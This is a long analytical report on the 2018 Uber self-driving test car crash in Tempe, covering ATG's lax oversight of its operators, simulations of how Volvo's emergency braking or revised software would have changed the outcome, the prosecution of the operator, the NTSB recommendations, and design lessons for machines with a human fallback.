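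ATG was less careful about making sure that its staff had taken in the phone policy. The policy was part of a booklet, and operators did not sign it separately. The operator had signed a general statement that she had read and would follow the rules in the driver programme. According to the NTSB's operations report, ATG went over the phone policy with her in the week of 12 June 2017, although the report also gives her hiring date as 23 June. The records are inconsistent, but she is very unlikely to have thought she was allowed to watch television at work.

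Enforcement was the larger weakness. The inward-facing cameras recorded every trip, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the video. ATG said managers made spot checks, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction. It could not say how many checks they had made, because it recorded only those that found a violation.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. ATG dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training, although its own rules called for dismissal in the most serious cases. The NTSB doesn't say what distinguished the two groups.

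The 18 offenders ATG found are a minimum, and the company had 254 operators in Tempe alone. Without the number of checks, nobody can tell whether ATG found them among 20 people or 200. It was finding between one and two a month while rarely checking, so by March 2018 it had good reason to think that others were using their phones undetected.

ATG also encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their peers. The change to one operator per car weakened peer reporting, because the colleague most likely to notice phone use was no longer there. Nobody reported the Tempe operator, and the NTSB found no evidence that ATG had looked at any video of her before the crash.

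Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors, or about one for every 16 operators, so each supervisor could have watched ten minutes of every operator's video in less than three hours a week. If the crash trip was typical of how this operator worked, ten minutes would almost certainly have been enough to catch her looking away from the road.

The NTSB traced these gaps to how ATG was organised. It had engineers working on the safety of the system, but no formal safety plan, operational safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB's operations report, the company instead relied on its general values to guide safety, including "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

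ATG did not follow its drug-testing policy either. The policy required tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator never took one. Her supervisor arrived at the scene immediately after the crash that killed Herzberg and could have asked her to take a test. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her, but it treated the missing tests as evidence that ATG did not enforce its own rules.

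### What ATG changed after the crash

When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in every car. The driver now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The person in the passenger seat did the tagging and helped with monitoring, so the driver no longer had a work-related reason to look down at the tablet.

After the crash, ATG installed a camera system that monitored the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. ATG described it as a coaching tool. The NTSB does not give the exact threshold, so a five-second look away like the operator's last one may or may not have set off the chime in time to help. Her 26.5-second look away on the first lap surely would have set it off.

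Several smaller changes dealt with the working conditions:

- ATG limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2 hours. The old limit was 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after 4.5 hours.
- It made the phone and disciplinary policies separate documents, which each operator had to acknowledge.
- It allowed any employee to raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.
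- It created a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the software, and hired people with experience in safety management to run it.

The shorter shifts address tiredness and boredom, which probably were not the problem on 18 March. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, and the stream had started before she reached the public road.

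ATG also began setting up a safety management system, a method common in aviation for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and checking that the safeguards work. It expected the work to take four to five years. The NTSB's only recommendation to ATG was to finish the system.

The NTSB found that adding a second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" the failures in oversight. That caution seems right, because ATG's slow laps in Pittsburgh provide little evidence of how well people would keep watching on longer routes at 45 mph. A camera can also show whether someone is facing the road, but not whether they are thinking about it.

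### Misconduct, or a predictable result of the job?

There is a good case that the operator's failure to watch the road was individual misconduct. She put the phone in place before the drive began, which is hard to describe as a lapse of attention. She knew she was supposed to be watching the road, and her later account to investigators did not match the records. The Tempe police concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted, and there is little reason to doubt them.

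The operator can be responsible for not watching the road even if the job made her behavior predictable and her employer should have planned for it. An employer with hundreds of people doing a monotonous task alone, with a phone in reach and almost no chance of being caught, can be confident that some will break the rules, even if it doesn't know which ones. ATG's own records also supported this expectation.

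I find this second view more useful, but complacency is a weaker explanation than the NTSB makes it sound. It accounts well for an operator whose eyes drift from the road after months without trouble, but setting up a show before the trip goes further than that. To show that complacency led to it, one would want to know whether she watched the road closely in her first weeks alone and less closely later, and the NTSB's gaze analysis covers only the crash trip. If she had been streaming shows since her first solo shift, the better explanation would be that she was alone and nobody was checking.

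The distinction affects the remedy less than one might expect, because live monitoring and a second person in the car would help with either problem. ATG already had a phone rule, and a stricter one would help mainly against misconduct. Replacing the operator would not have changed the job.

The NTSB combined the two views into one chain of causes. ATG's poor safety culture led to weak oversight and a lack of measures against complacency. These created the conditions for the operator's long distraction, which kept her from seeing Herzberg in time.

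The NTSB's recommendations suggest that it did not mainly blame the operator, although the first part of its probable cause statement gives that impression when read alone. It addressed all six recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to ATG.

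## Which design changes would have altered the outcome?

Leaving Volvo's emergency braking on would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The evidence for this change is the strongest, because track tests by outside bodies agree with Volvo's own simulation. Better prediction software would have given the car the most time to react, but the main evidence for it is Uber's own simulation. Braking hard as soon as the software recognised the emergency would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph. Nobody has published a simulation of how a second operator, or a camera monitoring the operator's attention, would have changed the outcome.

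### Volvo's simulation

Volvo modelled how City Safety, the XC90's factory warning and braking system, would have responded to Herzberg. Volvo used the car's recorded position and speed, then varied her walking speed and crossing angle to make 20 versions of her approach, each in a straight line at a constant pace. In the model, she counted as on a collision course once she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view, at 50 metres (164 feet).

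According to the NTSB, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. Even if the operator had done nothing, the car would have missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 simulations. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

In the 17 versions without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. Some experts doubted in May 2018 that the system could have prevented the crash. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports said in Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept...* (2018) that a car at that speed would not necessarily stop in time, though the system would certainly make the crash less severe. He may well have been right about stopping, but a pedestrian who is already crossing needs only a little extra time to get out of the way.

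Volvo chose the 20 versions to cover a range of movements, not according to how likely each was, so the result does not mean that City Safety had an 85 percent chance of preventing the crash. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its system would have worked.

The main caveat is that the model assumed ideal sensors. Haus (2021), a Virginia Tech dissertation on pedestrian and cyclist crashes, stresses that systems like this depend heavily on detecting a person early enough or far enough away. Herzberg was wearing a dark coat at night, and the dashcam video first shows only her shoes, about 2 seconds before impact. If Volvo's camera had performed no better than the dashcam, the warning would have come late, but the system would still have had about 0.6 seconds to recognise her before braking was due to start.

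Assuming ideal sensors also rules out radar interference, one of the reasons for switching Volvo's systems off. The simulation therefore describes a standard XC90, or a test car with the fixes that ATG made later. It doesn't show what would have happened if ATG had left City Safety on in March 2018, before those fixes.

### Was the car going too fast for City Safety?

Volvo states in its XC90 owner's manual that City Safety's warnings and automatic braking for pedestrians are deactivated above approximately 43 mph (70 km/h). The car was traveling at 44.6 mph when the simulated warning sounded, so on a strict reading, City Safety would have been inactive at that moment.

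The NTSB gives both the 43 mph ceiling and the simulation's results in its final report but does not reconcile them. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* does not mention the ceiling. Another edition of Volvo's manual puts the ceiling at 50 mph, which the car never reached.

The logged speeds suggest that a 43 mph limit on City Safety would have affected the warning more than the braking, because the car was already slowing for its right turn. If the exact limit was 70 km/h (43.5 mph), the car dropped below it about 1.35 seconds before the impact, almost exactly when the simulated braking began. If the limit was 43.0 mph, braking would have started about a quarter of a second later, after the car had travelled roughly another 5 metres. Both estimates assume that City Safety becomes active again as soon as the car slows below the limit.

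Another limit, on how much the system can slow the car, is harder to reconcile with Volvo's simulation. On its support page *City Safety*, Volvo states that the system can cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and cannot prevent a collision when the difference in speed is greater. In a safety document, Volvo likewise claims that the system can avoid pedestrian collisions only up to 45 km/h (28 mph). In the three simulated collisions, however, the car slowed from about 43.6 mph to less than 10 mph, a cut of more than 33 mph. Volvo's published figures may be conservative, or its simulation may have overestimated the system's performance.

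### What the track tests add

Track tests suggest that Volvo's published figures understate what its system could do. Euro NCAP, the European car safety testing programme, tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of driver assistance as the Tempe car. The S90 avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), well above the 28 mph Volvo claimed. But the S90 is a different model, and 37 mph is about 7 mph slower than the Tempe car was going.

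Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for motor insurers, matched the crash conditions more closely. The NTSB describes a closed-course test with the same model, year and speed as in the crash, in which a motorised dummy crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a significantly reduced speed. Lee (2018), in *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided*, reported that Thatcham also ran its test in the dark.

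Thatcham's testing is the best evidence on this question. It was done outside Volvo and Uber with real sensors. It was also run at the crash speed, which counts against the idea that the 43 mph ceiling would have kept City Safety from acting. However, the NTSB's final report does not give the number of runs or how many ended without contact, and the test car had no second set of radars on its roof and bumpers.

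The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, had also tested the XC90. Lee reported that the IIHS found the car "extremely capable" of avoiding pedestrians in track tests at 56 km/h (35 mph). David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, concluded that Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. Asked by Bloomberg, in a story Claims Journal carried, whether Herzberg would have lived, he said only that it was "possible". The headline on Lee's article, that the system would have avoided the crash outright, is stronger than Zuby's conclusion.

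The evidence is strong that a working City Safety system would have lowered the impact speed substantially, and fairly strong that it would have prevented the collision.

### Would the warning have been enough by itself?

ATG could have kept Volvo's warning and disabled only its braking. That would have avoided the conflict over the brakes but not the radar problem. Neither Volvo nor the NTSB published an estimate for a warning-only setup, but the logged speeds allow a rough one.

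When the simulated warning sounded, the car was about 157 feet from the point of impact. Braking at 0.92 g, the most the road allowed, it needed about 72 feet to stop. The operator would have had around 1.3 seconds to look up, understand what was happening and brake at full force. If she had taken 2 seconds, the car would still have been doing about 36 mph when it reached Herzberg.

The average driver in the manufacturers' takeover data would barely have responded to a warning in time, but this operator was looking at the bottom of the console and had been slower to respond to an alert earlier in the trip. A warning might have saved Herzberg, but it's a much weaker safeguard than automatic braking, and the 43 mph ceiling could have prevented the warning.

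IIHS's *Status Report* (2018) also discusses better headlights. These might have helped the cameras, but lidar and radar do not need them, and the operator was looking down for almost the whole approach.

### Would new prediction software have stopped the car?

After the crash, ATG rewrote the software's rules on tracking history and mid-block crossing. When the NTSB asked what difference this would have made in Tempe, ATG ran its September 2018 version on the recorded sensor data and reported these results:

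- The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres (290 feet) away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact.
- It predicted that she would cross the road into the car's path.
- It began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and the car did not hit her.

The braking part of this claim is easy to believe, because with 4 seconds left the car could have stopped in time with only moderate braking. If the prediction was right, the car would not have needed the operator or emergency braking.

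The prediction itself is harder to judge. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) correctly presented the result as something the company had told the NTSB. ATG ran the simulation on a crash its engineers had studied for months, and its changes were partly a response to that crash. The revised software could therefore do well in the simulation without being better at avoiding pedestrians in general. A better test would have used many other night-time crossings that the engineers had not seen, and would also have counted how often the software braked for people who were not going to cross. The NTSB reports no such test.

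The simulation also can't show which change accounted for the different result. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the September version included other changes, and ATG had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash. The new goal of crossing, for example, could have affected the outcome only if the software had first classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the old version never did.

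Uber could also have programmed the car to be more cautious around objects it couldn't identify. According to Lee, the IIHS argued that braking when the sensors first detected something would have given the software more time to identify Herzberg and given her more time to finish crossing. This seems right. By a rough calculation, if the car had begun slowing at a gentle 1.5 m/s² when the lidar first classified her as unknown, 5.2 seconds before the impact, it would have reached the crash site about 1.6 seconds later than it did. She would have walked another 8 feet or so, and would probably have been clear of the car.

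A rule that slowed the car for every unidentified object near its lane would not have required the software to recognise a pedestrian, which makes it more robust than the fix ATG simulated. The drawback is that, with software as unreliable as ATG's, the car could have slowed constantly. ATG could have measured how often by running the rule on recorded drives.

### What if the car had braked at 1.2 seconds?

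After the crash, ATG dropped the one-second hold, allowed mitigation braking and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB does not estimate how these changes alone would have affected the Tempe crash. The following calculation, which is not the NTSB's, assumes that the old software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, as it did, but then braked at once, up to ATG's limit of 7 m/s².

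1. The car was moving at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact.
2. Under the old jerk limit, the braking would still have been building up when the car reached Herzberg about 1.24 seconds later. The speed lost is half the jerk multiplied by the time squared, or 3.8 metres per second. The car would have hit her at 15.5 metres per second, about 35 mph.
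3. Under the new jerk limit, the braking would have reached 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. By then the car would have covered 6.6 metres and slowed to 18.1 metres per second.
4. It would then have braked at a steady 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.7 metres. The square of the final speed is 18.1² minus 2 × 7 × 15.7, or about 108. The car would have hit her at 10.4 metres per second, about 23 mph.

Removing the hold and allowing mitigation braking would have achieved little without the new jerk limit. The 23 mph figure is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the delay before the brakes respond, and each tenth of a second of delay would add almost 3 mph to the impact speed.

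In May 2018, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies the regulation of driverless cars, gave Jalopnik a lower estimate of the impact speed, 15 mph. He used the preliminary report's distance of 25 metres and assumed the car would brake at a constant 6.5 m/s² from the start. Most of the difference arises because the 23 mph estimate uses a shorter distance and allows time for the brakes to build up force.

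A collision at 23 mph is still serious, but far less likely to kill. Jalopnik cites a 2011 study of four years of American crashes between cars and pedestrians by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road safety charity. The study estimated the risk of death at 4 percent at 15 mph, 45 percent at 40 mph and 53 percent at 43 mph. The table estimates the risk at other speeds using an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the 15 mph and 40 mph figures.

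| Case | Impact speed | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| The crash as it happened | 39 mph | 42% |
| Immediate braking, old jerk limit | 35 mph | 31% |
| Immediate braking, new jerk limit | 23 mph | 10% |
| Volvo's three simulated collisions | Below 10 mph | Under 3% |

The car hit and killed Herzberg at 39 mph, so the relevant question is how many of the people killed at that speed would have survived a slower impact. If anyone who would die in a slower impact would also die in a faster one, then about 32 of every 42 people killed at 39 mph, or roughly three-quarters, would have survived at 23 mph. Only about a quarter would have survived at 35 mph.

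These averages come from an old study and cover pedestrians of all ages and cars of many shapes. The XC90 is a large SUV, so its true risks may be higher. But the drop in risk between 39 and 23 mph is large enough that the general conclusion should hold.

### Would these changes have caused more false alarms?

ATG's claim that false alarms did not rise after it removed the hold rests on its laps in Pittsburgh at 25 mph or less, where the software's task is much easier. Under the new limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph. At 45 mph, the software has to distinguish real hazards from false alarms from almost three times as far away, with less sensor data, and the object has more time to do something unexpected. A low rate of false alarms in Pittsburgh is therefore weak evidence of the rate on North Mill Avenue. The NTSB also gives no mileage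 for the Pittsburgh loop and no count of false alarms before or after the change.

Even if Uber's old software had responded to Herzberg just as late, testing at 25 mph would have limited the impact speed to 25 mph at most, and on the same curve her risk of death would have been about 12 percent. ATG could have made this change without new software, though it would have collected less data at the speeds it eventually wanted to drive.

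## Who was held responsible, and what changed in the rules?

Prosecutors charged only the operator over the crash. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a reduced charge and received three years of supervised probation. Another prosecutor had already found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Testing rules have changed much less than ATG's own practices did. In April 2026, four of the NTSB's six recommendations were still open.

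### What an NTSB finding can settle

The NTSB made its finding against the operator in an investigation where nobody had to prove or answer a charge. Federal regulations describe the agency's investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". The operator gave investigators an interview but was not a party to the investigation, while ATG and Volvo were. This was not unusual, but it makes the finding a poor basis for dividing legal blame between her and her employer.

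Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported, so no court decided in their case whether Uber was liable for her death. The settlement also meant that the law keeping NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages made little difference to the family.

### Why prosecutors did not charge Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County, to decide on charges. The earlier work was a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

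In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She said her office had thoroughly reviewed all the evidence, but she gave no reasons, so outsiders can't assess the decision. The letter covered only the company and did not mention individual managers or engineers. Polk made the decision more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on ATG's oversight and safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her mind, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime.

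Polk returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County, reasoning that the conflict had ended because Uber faced no charges. That reasoning is not fully convincing, because the operator's defence would rest partly on what Uber had failed to do. Prosecutors who had worked with Uber would still have to weigh its conduct in deciding how to treat its employee.

Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when. The NTSB later gave a similar warning about the dashboard recording.

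### The case against the operator

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* (*Arizona State Law Journal*). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. She was sentenced to three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) and an Associated Press report of the hearing in Newsday (2023).

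She was convicted of an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her three years of probation, due to end in July 2026. Because she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge, no jury decided whether her inattention amounted to homicide.

At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Defence lawyer Albert Jaynes Morrison argued that Uber should share the blame, saying a crash was inevitable once the company put her in the car without a second employee. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Maricopa County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said afterwards that the sentence was appropriate, given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

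In the Associated Press account, neither side argued over what Uber had told Vasquez about the car's limits. The prosecution didn't need to, because she had to watch the road whatever the car could do. The defence might have argued that she expected the car to brake, but the NTSB had already found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor. A trial could have brought out more, since lawyers could have questioned ATG's trainers under oath and asked to see the course material, but Vasquez pleaded guilty before one took place.

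The operator's lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. They said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her right knee, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. This matches the police finding that she kept looking towards a spot near her right knee. But it contradicts her statement to NTSB investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and her personal phone was in her purse. It also conflicts with the NTSB's conclusion that she was distracted by her personal phone, which she had put in the centre console.

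If the lawyers were right, Uber's messages helped distract the operator, which would strengthen the case that Uber shared the blame. But it would not show that she was watching the road, and ATG barred drivers from using any hand-held device.

### Did the nearest human absorb the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

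Uber's self-driving division, ATG, wrote the rules that limited the car's braking, switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system, removed the second operator and rarely reviewed video from its own cameras. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, decided none of these things, but she was the only one convicted of a crime. County attorney Sheila Polk had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling the division to the self-driving company Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE.

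Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates raised this objection as soon as prosecutors charged her. They wanted her employer, the carmaker and the road's designer held legally responsible as well. The case against the employer is the strongest, since the NTSB named three failures at ATG as contributing to the crash. The case against Volvo is much weaker, because its braking system would probably have prevented the crash if ATG had left it on. The NTSB did not list the road's design among the causes.

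Visual Expert, the website that carries Green's critique, objects that the NTSB described at length how badly people supervise automation and then blamed the supervisor anyway. The two positions are compatible, because one person's failure can explain a particular crash even if most people do the task badly. But the objection has some force against the order in which the NTSB listed the causes. The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect" of complacency, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". If so, ATG was in a better position to predict it than the operator was, and the NTSB could reasonably have put the company's failures first.

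Vasquez couldn't change the software, but she could have overridden it at any moment by touching the brake. To be ready to do that, she only had to follow a plain rule against using her phone. Arizona law also bars anyone who is driving from viewing a television broadcast or a video display, and it requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians, although it required Herzberg to give way when crossing outside a crosswalk. A defence lawyer might have argued that someone supervising an automated car isn't "driving" it, and her guilty plea left that question open.

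The law journal article raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That is probably unreasonable, but Vasquez did not need to respond instantly. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds.

The crumple-zone argument shows who else should have been held responsible for the crash better than it clears Vasquez. It would be much stronger if she had been watching the road, waited for the car to slow down, and then braked too late. ATG's design made that quite possible. Such an operator would have done nearly everything asked of her, and the public might still have seen only a driver who failed to stop.

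### The six recommendations

The NTSB sent its recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards. The table gives the status of the recommendations from two NTSB web pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated on 21 April 2026) and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The classification of the last one comes from Aurora (2021).

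| Number | Sent to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require companies testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment report | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including whether the company adequately monitors its operators' engagement | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Open, awaiting response |
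| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both Arizona measures | Closed on 15 December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system | Closed, "Exceeds Recommended Action" |

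The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. The Eno Center for Transportation explains that the federal transport department, which includes NHTSA, must answer them in writing but does not have to adopt them. It says many refusals are because of cost, since agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation and the NTSB doesn't.

In its reply of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) refused the NTSB's recommendations, writing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the recommended reports for safety. It did not mention cost. It called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety, and said it would reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement. It asked the NTSB to class its response as acceptable, but the NTSB did not.

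NHTSA's reason is a better argument against evaluating the reports than against requiring them, because an agency can collect reports before it knows how to evaluate them. Requiring them would also have produced more reports. When the NTSB wrote its report on the crash, 16 companies had submitted reports to NHTSA, while 62 held California permits to test with an operator.

Even on evaluation, NHTSA's argument applies to less than it seems to. The NTSB accepted that it is difficult to measure how well an ADS perceives the road. But nobody needs an agreed measure of perception to ask whether a company monitors its operators, how many people it puts in the car, or what the car does when it detects an emergency. The answers would have shown most of what went wrong in Tempe.

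The NTSB was still waiting for Arizona's response more than six years after it wrote to the governor, Doug Ducey.

Uber ATG, the company with the worst record in 2018, did more than the NTSB asked, while the regulators responsible for all the other companies did less. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the NTSB's classification of Uber ATG's response "definitely rare" and said only five other highway recommendations had received it since 2010. Aurora, which by then owned the division, had every reason to publicise this, but the NTSB made the judgement. Aurora described the recommendation as recently closed when it published its interview with Sumwalt in June 2021. The NTSB gives the closing date as 26 April 2024, but the earlier date is more likely because Sumwalt was still chairman when he discussed the classification.

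### What the rules require in 2026

In the US, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. After a later NTSB investigation, Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020) quoted NHTSA as saying that states hold drivers responsible for operating their vehicles. The NTSB had argued in its Tempe report that this division may not suit test cars, because the computer and the operator share the driving and it may be unclear which of them is in control.

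In April 2026 the NTSB still found no federal requirements for managing safety risk when companies test automated driving systems (ADS) on public roads. Self-assessment reports remained voluntary, NHTSA did not evaluate them, and many contained little meaningful safety information. NHTSA's 2017 guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring operators would be reasonable. The NTSB repeated its requests for evaluated safety information on systems under development and for performance standards on driver engagement in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a response to an early step towards federal rules.

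Federal rules for commercial drivers did not cover ATG's operators either. The Volvos weighed less than the 10,001-pound threshold, so the operators did not need a commercial licence.

NHTSA can still act when it finds a dangerous defect. The agency has investigated and recalled vehicles with automated technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). But it usually uses this power after something has gone wrong. A company planning to delay its car's emergency braking by a second, as ATG did, would not have to submit that plan to a federal risk review first.

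In 2026, in its newest recommendations on monitoring, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that can detect many short glances away from the road adding up over time, and can tell a look at a phone from a look at the road. Detecting repeated glances would have been relevant in Tempe, where the operator looked down 23 times in about three minutes. But these are only recommendations, and they cover ordinary cars that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, not employees testing an automated driving system.

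State rules on testing automated vehicles differ widely, and in June 2019, 21 states had none. The table shows what three states required of companies testing with an operator aboard, as the NTSB described their rules that year. The states may have amended those rules since.

| | California | Pennsylvania | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Permit required | Voluntary permit, which all six testing companies had obtained | None needed |
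| Operator | Special training; must control the car or actively monitor it | Training plan; must control the car or actively monitor it; measures against fatigue and inattention | Same as any driver |
| Second operator | Not listed | Above 25 mph, unless the single operator has enhanced training | Not required |
| Emergencies | Earlier testing in controlled conditions; crash reports | Earlier simulated and closed-course testing; safety measures for when the ADS disengages | No special conditions |

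Pennsylvania's guidance came closest to addressing the problems in Tempe, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. The guidance would have put pressure on ATG either to keep a second operator in the car at 45 mph or to give a single operator enhanced training. Its emergency provision would have helped less, because it covered what happens when the ADS disengages, and the Tempe car's ADS stayed engaged until the operator took the wheel just before the impact.

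California's permit required the operator to monitor the car actively, which ATG's own rules already required of Vasquez. The state also required companies to report each year how often their systems disengaged. Critics cited by the NTSB warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, Arizona's governor issued an order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to reach a safe state after a failure. Companies that tested with an operator aboard did not have to submit anything. The order in effect treated the operator as a sufficient safeguard, without requiring companies to show that anyone checked whether the operator was watching the road.

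The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the order allowing testing stayed in force for other companies. In late 2019 the NTSB noted that they could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. In its April 2026 summary, the NTSB reported that some states now require companies to show how they manage risk before they test, but many still do not.

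## What should designers of robots with a human fallback take from the crash?

A machine that relies on a person has to stay reasonably safe when that person is late, mistaken or looking elsewhere. Uber's car did not, and a warehouse vehicle, delivery robot or robotaxi can have the same weakness, whether the person sits inside it or works remotely.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles about their remote assistants, who advise a vehicle's software when it requests help. All seven companies employ them. The companies' replies and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, give a fair picture of present practice, although the companies were defending their methods and Markey is a critic of them.

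### Decide first what happens if nobody answers

ATG built its emergency procedure around an operator who would respond, and when she didn't, the car planned only a gradual slowdown. It is better for designers to first choose the safest action the machine can take without human input, make that the default, and let the operator improve on it.

Several companies claim that their vehicles don't depend on a person's response to stay safe. Aurora (2026), which bought Uber's self-driving division, told Senator Markey that its driverless trucks must stay safe even if a remote specialist never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional wrote that its cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection during a request for remote help. Waymo designed its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms it.

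The drawback is that the machine sometimes stops in an awkward place and stays there. Motional may have to send staff to the car. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a stranded car as a last resort, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph.

Designers can use a simple test to check what the vehicle does by default when no human responds. They can leave the remote desk empty or cut the link, run every hazard in the test programme, and see whether the results are acceptable. This would also address a fair criticism from Markey's office that the companies' assurances assume a vehicle can reach the side of the road without advice.

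### Compare the time a person needs with the time left

In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator had taken 3 seconds to respond to an earlier alert. ATG could have found this mismatch by calculating how long before impact its alert would sound in a typical emergency and comparing that with any published takeover time.

For each hazard, the time left when the alert sounds has to cover the link delay, the person's response and the machine's stopping time. The estimate of the person's response should come from the slow end of the range, such as the slowest 5 percent of responses, because some people take much longer than the average. If the total is longer than the time left, the person is not a safeguard against that hazard. The designer then has to give the job to the machine, lower its speed or improve its sensors, each of which takes money or time. Staging hazards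 in the middle of an ordinary shift would give more realistic response times than a test the operator knows is coming.

A small mobile robot shows how quickly the time runs out. The assumptions are as follows:

- The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, towards a person standing 2 metres ahead.
- It brakes at a steady 2 m/s², so it needs 0.56 metres to stop.
- Its own sensors and software take 0.2 seconds to detect the person and start braking.
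- A remote operator gets an alert at the same moment. The link adds 0.3 seconds in total, for the picture to reach the operator and the command to return.

Without braking, the robot reaches the person in 1.33 seconds. The table uses average takeover times from the review by Liang and colleagues, which are 0.83 seconds for the fastest manufacturer, 1.14 seconds across manufacturers and 2.72 seconds in the research literature.

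| Who triggers the stop | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 0.2 s | 0.86 m | Stops 1.14 m short |
| Operator, 0.83 s response | 1.13 s | 2.26 m | Hits at about 1 m/s |
| Operator, 1.14 s response | 1.44 s | 2.72 m | Hits at full speed |
| Operator, 2.72 s response | 3.02 s | 5.09 m | Hits at full speed |

The operator would have to respond within about 0.66 seconds to stop the robot in time. The drivers in the review were sitting in the car they had to control, and a remote operator would probably be slower, so only the stop triggered on the robot itself is fast enough.

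It isn't always enough either. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot is still moving at about 0.25 metres per second when they meet, so it would have to slow down before anyone came that close. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. Part 2 of ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots, has a compulsory annex on the required distance (ISO, 2025).

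#### How much does the link delay matter?

Less than the public argument suggests. The one-way delays that companies gave to Markey's office were:

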